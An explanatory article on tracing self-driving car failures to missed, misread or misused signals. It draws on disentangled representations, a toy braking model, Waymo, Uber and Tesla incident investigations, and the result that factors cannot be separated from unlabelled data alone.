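# Tracing driving failures to their causes with disentangled representations

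## One failure, several possible causes

When a self-driving car enters an intersection against a red light, the failure looks the same from outside but can have at least three causes. In a missed signal, the software never registers the traffic light, so the numbers it uses to choose an action contain no trace of it. In a misread signal, the software registers the light but gets its state or meaning wrong, for example by taking red for green or by taking the light for one that governs another lane. In a misused reading, the software correctly registers a red light, but prediction or planning still chooses the wrong action.

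Attribution means assigning a particular failure to the factor or component that caused it. This is difficult in a car whose software learned to drive from examples, because the evidence is in long lists of numbers that training produced and nobody designed. One proposal is to use disentangled representations, which store each property of the scene separately, and correct the properties one at a time until the failure goes away. This is sensible, but a car with only two internal numbers is enough to show one way it fails.

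In May 2026 a motorist in Dallas filmed a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. According to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, the car kept moving forward as though it was about to turn, then drove into traffic against the red light. No one was hurt. Waymo said the light looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, but that still leaves several possible causes. The car's software may fail to detect a dim light, or detect it but assign the wrong colour. It may also mark the light "colour unknown", and if the planner then treats that as permission to go, the planner is partly at fault.

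The distinction matters because the causes need largely different repairs. If the car missed the signal, engineers need better sensing or more training examples of similar lights. If it detected the light but misread it, they need to improve the classification step that identifies the colour or matches lights to lanes. If it read the light correctly but misused the reading, they have to change prediction or planning. More pictures of dim red lights won't help a car that had already recorded the light as red. The safety argument changes too, because evidence that a camera finds nearly every traffic light doesn't show what the planner does afterwards.

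Regulators have run into the same problem. NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 7 October into Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system in an estimated 2.9 million Tesla cars. It had 18 complaints and one media report about red lights, and it grouped together cars that failed to stay stopped, to stop fully, or to detect and display the right signal state. In six further reports, a car drove into the intersection against a red light and crashed, and at least some of these cars seem to have stopped completely first. A complete stop makes it less likely that the system missed the red light, but does not rule it out, because the car may have stopped for the vehicle in front, or the recorded colour may have flipped while it waited.

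On 3 December NHTSA (2025) wrote to Tesla asking for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline was to list how the system perceived and classified signals and their states, whether that perception was accurate, and, separately, what driving response the system planned. A complete answer would nearly be enough to assign each crash to one of the three causes, if the system records this information.

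Some failures can fit more than one category. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that one of two recalls Waymo announced in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer. If the software dropped the officer from its record as soon as the view was blocked, this was a missed signal when it mattered, even though the car had detected and obeyed the same signal shortly before. If the software kept the officer on record and the car still planned badly, it was a misused reading. Each category describes what the software had on record at one moment, so whoever classifies the failure has to choose which moment to examine.

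### Encoders, factors and interventions

How hard it is to trace a failure to its cause depends a good deal on the system's architecture. A modular system has separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers can log what each part passes to the next. If the log shows no traffic light when the car ran the red light, the car missed the signal. If it shows a green light, the car misread the signal, and if it shows a red one, the fault is in a later part of the system. An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor input into a driving action or trajectory, and it may not contain an entry for "traffic light, red" anywhere.

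The encoder of an end-to-end model turns sensor input into a latent representation, a list of numbers on which the model bases its later decisions. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the encoder as a function f that turns an input X into a representation Z = f(X). A second function g computes the output from Z. For a car, X might be the last few camera frames and g(Z) the path that the car will follow.

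A factor is one property of the scene that can vary, such as whether a traffic light is present, its colour, or the distance to the stop line. A representation is disentangled when each factor has its own coordinate or block of coordinates. Otherwise it is entangled. *Disentangled Representation Learning*, a survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), repeats an older definition that most of the field relies on: a single latent variable should respond to changes in a single factor and stay relatively unaffected by changes in the others. A common practice dataset shows a simple object in a room and has six factors (the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle). If only the wall colour changes, only the coordinate or block for wall colour should change in a disentangled representation.

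Li and colleagues count a representation as having recovered the true factors if each coordinate matches one factor, up to reordering and invertible rescaling. For example, a network may store the colour of the light in its seventh coordinate, with red as −3, and an engineer who knows this can still use the representation. Li and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, often more realistic, under which blocks of coordinates match blocks of factors, and the factors within a block may be mixed in any way.

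The remaining idea, intervention, comes from the study of causes. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value without changing the mechanisms that determine the others. Researchers usually make this precise with a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. The overwriting test applies a rough version of this to a failed drive by replacing one part of the representation with its correct value and checking whether the failure disappears.

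### The test on two numbers

Suppose a car's representation consists of two numbers, p and s. p is 1 if the representation contains a traffic light and 0 if it does not, and s is 1 if it contains a red traffic light and 0 if it does not. The car brakes when p + s is at least 1.5. When the car approaches a red light, the correct values are p = 1 and s = 1. Their sum is 2, so a car with these values brakes.

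A car that misreads the signal and a car that misses it both fail to brake, but correcting s alone distinguishes the two failures. The car that misreads the signal has p = 1 and s = 0. The sum is 1, so it drives on. Overwriting s with its correct value raises the sum to 2, and the car brakes. The car that misses the signal has p = 0 and s = 0. Correcting either value alone raises the sum only to 1, so the car brakes only when both are corrected.

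A misused reading cannot happen under this rule, because the rule is right. Suppose instead that someone had set the threshold at 2.5. The car would then hold (1, 1) and still drive on, and overwriting would achieve nothing, since both numbers are already correct. So each of the three causes has its own signature: correcting s is enough, or correcting both is necessary, or no correction helps. (A car with two faults at once can still fool the test. If it holds (1, 0) and also has the threshold of 2.5, no correction helps, and an engineer would blame the planning and overlook the misreading.)

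Now store the same information differently. Let

u = (p + s)/√2 and v = (p − s)/√2.

The variables u and v keep all the information in p and s, because p = (u + v)/√2 and s = (u − v)/√2. The braking rule p + s ≥ 1.5 becomes u ≥ 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The correct values (1, 1) become (u, v) = (1.41, 0), the misreading becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the miss remains (0, 0). The car does exactly what it did before in every scene.

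The test no longer distinguishes the two failures. In both, correcting u alone raises it to 1.41 and the car brakes, while correcting v alone leaves u below the threshold and the car drives on.

| Overwritten with its correct value | Misread signal | Missed signal |
|---|---|---|
| s alone | brakes | drives on |
| p alone | drives on | drives on |
| p and s | brakes | brakes |
| u alone | brakes | brakes |
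| v alone | drives on | drives on |
| u and v | brakes | brakes |

Correcting only u in the misreading also gives a point that corresponds to no scene. The point is (1.41, 0.71), which is p = 1.5 and s = 0.5 in the old coordinates. The car brakes, but it does so for a situation that could never have occurred, so its braking is little help in finding out what went wrong on the road.

A misused reading can still be told apart from a wrong one after the change of coordinates, because with the bad threshold no correction of u or v helps. Engineers can therefore separate faults of perception from faults of planning without a disentangled representation, as long as they have the correct value of the whole representation and a definite point in the network where perception ends and planning begins. Disentangling helps when they want to know which part of the perception failed.

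In this example, an engineer could convert u and v back into p and s and run the test there, because the formulas are given. A trained network doesn't come with such formulas, and engineers can't work them out from unlabelled driving data without further assumptions.

### Why good driving is no guarantee

A car can drive well without having its internal numbers in good order, and the example is not a rare exception. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two linear layers, in which a matrix W₁ turns the input into hidden numbers and a matrix W₂ turns those into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden numbers but leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel. The step from (p, s) to (u, v) is one such Q, and it turns the car's weights of (1, 1) on p and s into (√2, 0) on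 u and v. To show how much freedom this leaves, Braun, Grant and Saxe picked a solution in which the hidden representations of a set of items trace the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its task.

Braun and colleagues prove that a network can have low error on new data, or be robust to noise in its inputs, without its hidden numbers reflecting the structure of the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does force them to reflect it, but fixes only how similar the representations of different inputs are. The representations can still be rotated or reflected, and swapping (p, s) for (u, v) is a reflection. So a network could be robust to noise in its weights and still fail the engineer in exactly the way the table shows. The proofs cover linear networks. Their simulations of nonlinear networks suggest the same result, though a network that drives a car is very different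 from the ones they simulated.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two small networks that output the same image of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the behaviour of every hidden unit can also be shown as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the other by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the same image. The Picbreeder network had parts that corresponded, at least roughly, to separate features of the picture. In the trained network, individual features were split across different parts, and unrelated features interfered with one another.

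This is a toy example, and Kumar and colleagues present their extension to large models as a hypothesis. They also do not claim that gradient descent must always end this way. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a reason to expect it often: well-separated representations are rare among all those that solve a given problem, so training that rewards only correct outputs will seldom produce one. The practical consequence, which *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states in general terms, is that two representations can match on everything anyone observes but differ once someone intervenes, as the two cars in the example do.

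### Factors that depend on one another

The numbers p and s are themselves flawed because they are not independent. A light must be present to have a colour, so the combination (0, 1) would mean a red light that is not there. The test creates this state when it corrects s alone after a missed signal.

The dependence also causes errors in methods that look for factors automatically. Wang and colleagues report that many of these methods assume the true factors are statistically independent, and some push the coordinates towards zero correlation. Suppose a car meets three kinds of scene equally often: no light, a light that is not red, and a red light. Then p and s each have variance 2/9, and their covariance is 1/9, so they are correlated. The covariance of u and v is half the difference between the variances of p and s, which is zero. A method that rewards uncorrelated coordinates would therefore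 score u and v higher, although that pair ruins the test. The covariance of u and v is exactly zero here because the three scenes are equally frequent, but p and s are correlated at any frequencies if some scenes have no light and some have a red one.

Some researchers have therefore given up the assumption of independence. The survey gives the example of a lamp shining on a swinging pendulum. The lamp's position and the pendulum's angle together determine the shadow's position and length, so it would not be sensible for a representation to treat the shadow as independent of them. The representation can still give the shadow its own coordinate, along with an equation for how the shadow depends on the lamp and the pendulum.

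In the traffic light example, the test result depends on whether s is recomputed after p is corrected. Let c = 1 if the pixels at the light's position look red, and let the car compute s = p × c, so that it looks for a colour only where it has found a light. Suppose the car misses a red light and an engineer sets p = 1 and recomputes s. If the colour classifier works, s becomes 1 and the car brakes, so correcting p is enough. If the engineer only overwrites p in the stored list, s stays at 0 and the car drives on until someone corrects s as well. The table therefore shows a need for two corrections partly because stored numbers were edited without recomputing the values that depend on them. An engineer who skipped that step might wrongly conclude that the colour classifier had failed too.

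## Three road failures and what was learned of their causes

Anyone could diagnose the car with two numbers by reading p and s. After a failure on a real road, investigators depend on what the software recorded and what the company hands over, and the public sees only part of that. Waymo has explained why its cars drove past stopped school buses, but most of the violations that regulators have counted came after the company had fixed the fault it described. After a fatal crash in 2018, federal investigators published a moment-by-moment record of how Uber's software had classified a pedestrian in the last six seconds before the car hit her. The investigation of Tesla's red-light crashes is at an earlier stage, and the public can learn more from the regulator's questions than from any answers.

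### Waymo's explanation

All 50 US states require drivers to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) extended. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. NHTSA (2025), in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, reported that the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm.

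On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering the software in 3,067 cars, all of which it owns and had already updated. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives an unusually specific cause. The software has long had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and by mid-September it was in wide use. With the new predictions, a car that was yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out.

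On this account the car had registered the bus and was yielding to it, so the failure was a misused reading. That category covers both prediction and planning, and this failure depended on both. Waymo says the rule about clearing the way did no harm until the new predictions arrived. The new predictions would have done no harm here if a bus's stop signals had overridden the rule. Either restoring the old predictions or changing the rule should therefore have ended the failures, so an engineer could correctly call either part faulty.

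Waymo updated the rule so that the software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying put for a bus with active signals. The company does not say in the recall report whether it also corrected the predictions. If it did not, they could still cause problems in other situations where the new ranking offers no protection. The update also contained other improvements around school buses, so even a clear drop in violations afterwards would not prove that the new ranking caused it.

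All this is Waymo's own account. Waymo is best placed to know the cause because outsiders can't examine its cars' internal records, but it also has a stake in how the fault is explained. The dates are consistent with its account. The first event it knows of was on 22 September, and the 12 traffic citations it links to the fault all date from between 25 September and 14 November. But Waymo itself decided which citations to link to the fault, so the dates support its account less than they seem to.

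The Austin school district reported a higher count than Waymo's 12. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official's email to Waymo, mentions a letter from the district that documented 19 violations. By 1 December the district had counted a 20th citation, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). If the district and Waymo were counting the same kind of thing, Waymo's count leaves out at least eight of Austin's 20. Some may have happened before the new software was in wide use, and others may have had a different cause. Waymo does not explain the difference in its recall report.

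Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district was less confident and had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesman told CBS News that the company refused.

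### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, apparently for a different reason. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order a recall, set out the first facts in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

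At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with several lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. There was no crash.

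The software probably did not miss the signal, since the prompt shows that it had registered something that might be a school bus with active signals. The worker then gave the wrong answer. If the software accepted it, its next step followed correctly from a false premise, and the failure was a misread signal, with the error made by a person outside the car.

Waymo's November update would not have helped with that. It changed what the car does when a school bus has active signals, but the worker had just told the software that this bus had none, so the new ranking would not have applied, however well it worked.

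The diagnosis depends on the software's own estimate of the signals before and after the worker replied, which the NTSB has not published. The software may have been uncertain from the camera images and relied on the worker. Or it may have already classified the signals as active, and the worker's "No" overruled a correct reading. In that case the fault would lie in how much weight the system gives a human answer. It is also not public what the worker could see, or whether the passing traffic influenced the answer. The preliminary facts don't show whether Waymo needs a clearer video feed, better training for remote staff, or a rule that no remote answer can cancel a confident detection of flashing lights.

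NHTSA had asked for evidence of this kind before the incident, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. It asked for the criteria that the software or remote staff use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus. It also requested video of any remote involvement in each violation, and a rendering of the scene with the car's planned paths and the trajectories it had predicted for other road users. Finally, it asked for an explanation of each decision, with further views of perception and planning wherever the video left the behaviour unclear.

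Such a rendering would make it possible to check Waymo's account against each violation. If the diagnosed fault caused a violation, the records should show that, just before moving off, the car calculated that it was blocking a priority vehicle. A violation without that calculation needs another explanation, even if the car's behavior looked similar from outside.

### Violations after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA wants to judge whether the remedy was adequate and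 find out what caused the later incidents; the agency has not concluded that the remedy failed.

The word "majority" is hard to interpret because NHTSA withheld both the total and the number that came from Waymo as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post whose author read the opening document. The document does list eight citations from the Austin district, a figure that matches none of the district's own totals.

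The lengths of the two periods also matter. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year when NHTSA opened the query. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fault Waymo diagnosed caused six violations a month and everything else caused four. That gives 20 violations in two months. A perfect repair would leave four a month, or 24 over the next six school months. More than half of the 44 violations would then have come after the fix, even though Waymo's diagnosis was right and its repair worked completely.

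Now suppose that the diagnosed fault caused all ten violations a month, and that the repair only cut them to four. The monthly counts would be the same as in the first version, but Waymo would have to finish repairing the fault it found instead of looking for others. Distinguishing the two cases requires working out what caused each of the later violations, which NHTSA has taken on.

The incident of 12 January is the best public evidence for the first version, because Waymo's account of the recall doesn't cover the wrong answer from Michigan. But one incident doesn't show that most of the later violations involved remote staff, or that the original fault is gone. Waymo's diagnosis could be correct for the cars the company examined, and the same violation could still have several other causes.

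Waymo's latest response, reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), is that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If so, one of its changes may have worked, but the company does not say in the statement what was wrong. Citations also depend on violations being detected. Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on people who happened to be watching.

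Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks two of Waymo's fixes have already failed. By his rough estimate, its cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at passing school buses, the opposite of what Peña claimed. He also argues that if the fault was new, the miles Waymo had driven safely on earlier software are little evidence of how the current software behaves around school buses.

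NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The release that exposed the fault is dated 20 August. By Waymo's account, the release changed how the software predicts other road users, and an old rule that had caused no known trouble then began sending cars past school buses. A mileage total won't reveal this kind of interaction in advance, but a test might if it replays encounters with school buses and checks the intermediate predictions as well as the final path.

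Two other Waymo recalls differ in how clearly they separate failures of perception from failures of action. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that may detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. As described, this is a misused reading. In a report on freeway construction zones, Waymo (2026) blamed software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first fault would be a misused reading and the second a missed signal, but it is unclear whether both occurred in the same event or whether "and/or" covers several events. By then, Waymo had already restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes.

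### Uber's crash in Tempe

The public has the kind of record for Uber that it still lacks for Waymo. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with a safety operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software recorded at each stage. The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

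| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
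| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's way |

Uber's software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its label for her changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. Without that history it could not estimate her speed, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would travel along her lane, and neither prediction had her crossing in front of the car.

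A person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than five metres in four seconds, so the measurements included the pedestrian's sideways movement, but it was spread over several short tracks that the software did not join up. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but a third feature delayed the car's response. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before acting on an emergency, to limit the harm from false alarms. The pause left time to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, braked after the car had hit Herzberg.

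This record rules out a missed signal more confidently than anyone outside Waymo can for the school buses. Choosing between the other two causes is harder, because the software both misread her and mishandled its readings. It failed to give her a correct, steady label, and it discarded her past positions. Either error would have mattered less without the other. The pause then used up most of the remaining time.

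A log does not show which single correction would have saved the pedestrian. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, and according to the NTSB, that version recognised her as a pedestrian and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber had changed several things by then, so the result does not show which change was enough.

The NTSB also used the word "cause" more broadly than a software engineer would. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's weak assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. These findings explain why the operator did not step in, whereas the software faults only help explain why she needed to.

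### Tesla's red lights and lost vehicles

The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving is more complicated because a human driver is supposed to supervise the system, which shows the driver some of what it detects. When NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2025, it set out to assess the system's ability to detect traffic signals, display them to the driver and respond to them. Some drivers had complained that the display showed the wrong signal state, and others that the car didn't warn them what it was about to do at a red light.

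A driver's photograph of the screen is useful evidence, but it can't establish what the planning software was using. If the display shows green at a red light, that suggests the software misread the signal, and if it shows red while the car drives on, that suggests a fault at a later stage. Both inferences assume that the display and the planning software use the same reading. NHTSA did not take this for granted in its December request. It asked for a timeline of each crash that listed what the system indicated to the driver separately from what it perceived and planned, and it also asked about conflicts between the indications and the planned responses.

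Several of the incidents took place at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and after working with the state police, NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. A failure that recurs in one place suggests a cause specific to that place, such as an awkwardly mounted signal, an unusual lane layout or an error in the map. In its request, NHTSA asks whether the perceived signals conflicted with the map data, and how the system resolves such conflicts.

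Tesla has since taken action at Joppa, but NHTSA does not describe what Tesla did. A local correction, such as a change to the map, might stop the violations there without explaining why the system depended on the map. If the same weakness exists at other intersections, a correction limited to Joppa would not fix them.

By 3 December NHTSA had 14 crash reports, four media reports and 62 complaints, up from 44 complaints in October. These totals cover wrong-way driving and lane violations as well as red lights. NHTSA gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer a request for information, which included the causes and mechanism of the alleged defect. The inquiry was then a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, and neither the opening document nor the request contains a finding on why any of the cars went through a red light.

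NHTSA (2026), in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, reported in March that it was moving a separate inquiry to the next stage, an engineering analysis. The inquiry covers crashes in sun glare, airborne dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. Tesla's system relies on cameras alone, and a separate function is supposed to detect when their view is impaired and warn the driver. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in which this function failed to detect the problem, failed to warn the driver in time, or both. In each of these crashes, NHTSA found, the system also "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead.

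That finding shows that these crashes involved missed signals, but no one can yet say whether the red-light failures did too. It also doesn't distinguish between two faults that need different repairs. A car that never detected the vehicle ahead needs better sensing in glare, while a car that detected it and then lost it may need better tracking, so that the system does not lose an object when the camera is briefly blinded. The failure to warn the driver is a further fault, since a driver who knows that the cameras are not seeing well can take over whether or not the system has registered the car ahead.

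Tesla began work on an update to the warning function in June 2024. By the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. NHTSA also did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crashes before and after, as it is trying to do with Waymo. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

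### What the records could settle

The Uber record was so informative because it showed the object's label, its predicted path and the car's planned action together at every moment. Investigators could see that a change of label usually reset the prediction to "stationary", which a log of labels alone would not have shown. Waymo presumably has similarly detailed records, since it traced a violation to a calculation about blocking a bus, but the public has only its summary. For Tesla's low-visibility crashes, NHTSA could report whether the vehicle ahead was on record, but could not publicly explain why it was missing.

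All of this depends on the software having outputs that people can read. Uber's log contained the words "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" because engineers had chosen those categories and built the software around them. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA assumes there is a similar record of the signal's state, which an end-to-end model may not have. Engineers can train such a model to output a signal state as it drives, but, as with the dashboard display, the driving may not depend on the state shown.

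## Why factors cannot be separated from unlabelled data alone

Cars record far more driving than people could label, so it would be convenient if a network trained on unlabelled recordings learned separate coordinates for a traffic light's presence, colour and distance. In 2017 and 2018, several research groups proposed methods meant to do this for simple pictures. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) then showed with a theorem and a very large experiment that engineers cannot rely on such methods. Most later work gives the network some extra information about the factors.

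### The variational autoencoder

The methods are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress and restore images. The encoder takes an image x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent coordinate. The training program draws a value for each coordinate from the distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and these values form the code z. The decoder then produces an approximation of the image from z. After training, researchers usually use the means as the representation.

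Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

In the first term, p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given the code z, and E is the average over draws of z. This term is high when the rebuilt image is close to the original. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution of codes for this image. The designers fix the prior, p(z), in advance, usually with every coordinate independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

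With this prior, the penalty for a single coordinate is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero if the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but then the coordinate carries no information. If the encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for an image, the penalty is about 2.3. Training will tend to keep that precision only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than the penalty.

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the penalty by a number β:

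E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

An ordinary VAE has β = 1. With β = 4, the penalty for the precise coordinate is 9.2 instead of 2.3. Averaged over all images, the penalty is the sum of two quantities, and a larger β pushes both down. The first is the mutual information between image and code, or how much information the code carries about the image. The second is the distance between the prior and the distribution of codes over the whole dataset.

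Researchers had a reason to expect each quantity to produce separate factors. If the code can hold only a little information, the network must describe the image efficiently, and listing the factors that produced it may be the most efficient way. The second quantity pushes the coordinates towards independence, because the prior treats them as independent. If the true factors are also independent, one coordinate per factor looks like the natural solution.

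A large β also discards detail about the image, because it penalizes the mutual information between the image and the code. In a road scene, it could remove a distant traffic light from the code, since the light covers few pixels and a decoder can rebuild the image almost perfectly without it. The method itself would then cause the signal to be missed. To reduce this loss of detail, two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on the dependence between coordinates.

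### Two descriptions of the same images

The theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns two or more factors z that vary continuously and independently. For any such factors, infinitely many invertible functions f produce new variables f(z) that have exactly the same distribution as z but each depend on every original factor (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere).

Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the distance to the car ahead and z₂ the brightness of the scene, each rescaled to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose they are independent. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

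w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)/(2π), which depends only on z₁² + z₂². A rotation preserves this sum, since w₁² + w₂² = z₁² + z₂², so w₁ and w₂ are also independent and normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation as z₁ and z₂. But each of them mixes distance and brightness. For example, raising only the brightness of a scene, from z = (1, 0) to z = (1, 2), changes w from (0.71, 0.71) to (−0.71, 2.12).

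Suppose that a decoder g turns z into the right image. A second decoder can take w, rotate it back to z and then apply g. If both decoders receive random codes from the prior, they produce the same images equally often. Unlabelled images therefore cannot show whether z or w is the true description, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. Penalising dependence does not help, because the factors within each pair are already independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinitely many images would not settle the question.

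The normal distribution simplifies the example but is not essential. In the general proof, the researchers stretch each factor separately until it is normally distributed, apply a rotation or reflection that mixes all of them, and then undo the stretching. This works for a uniform distribution, for example.

The theorem does not cover factors with only a few possible values, such as the colour of a light, but the same problem can arise with them. Let a = 1 if the light is red and b = 1 if it is raining, and suppose the light is red in half of rainy scenes and half of dry ones. Define c as 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Then c is also 1 in half of rainy scenes and half of dry ones, so the pair (c, b) has the same distribution as (a, b). A network that stored c and b would have mixed the colour of the light with the rain, and nobody could tell from the statistics of c and b.

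Locatello and colleagues call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because researchers had known of similar ambiguities since 1999. It applies to methods that learn only from unlabelled images, one at a time, and assume nothing about how the images were produced. There are three ways to avoid it. Labels give the value of a factor directly. Weak supervision gives less information, for instance that two images have most of their factors in common. Structural assumptions restrict the factors or the way they combine into an image. For example, a result from 1994 shows that independent sources can be recovered from a linear mixture if they are not normally distributed. A camera image is not a linear mixture of distance and brightness, so this assumption doesn't help with driving images.

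A network's architecture can also favour one solution over another, and it may happen to favour the true factors. The theorem does not rule this out, so experiments were needed to test whether existing methods had such a bias.

### More than 12,000 trained models

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, including the β-VAE and FactorVAE, on seven datasets of simple objects such as flat shapes, toys and cars. Three of the datasets were harder versions of the flat shapes, with random colours, noise, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background. The researchers knew the true factors of every image, so they could score each representation against those factors.

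They trained every method on every dataset with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. All models had the same architecture, with ten latent coordinates.

Method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases a poor setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. The researchers had fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. Even then, two engineers using the same method, settings and data could end up with quite different representations because of the seed.

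An engineer with unlabelled data cannot get around this by training 50 models and keeping the best one, because all the scores in the study require knowing the true factors. The researchers looked for a substitute among quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the training objective, and found no clear pattern.

They also tested whether good settings carry over from one dataset to another. They picked the setting that scored best on one measure, trained a model with it under a new seed, and compared that model with a randomly chosen one. The model with the picked setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure, 59.3% of the time on a different dataset, and 54.9% of the time when the measure also changed, which is little better than chance.

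As the penalty grew, the codes drawn during training generally became less correlated, as intended. But the means, which people use as the representation after training, generally became more correlated. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

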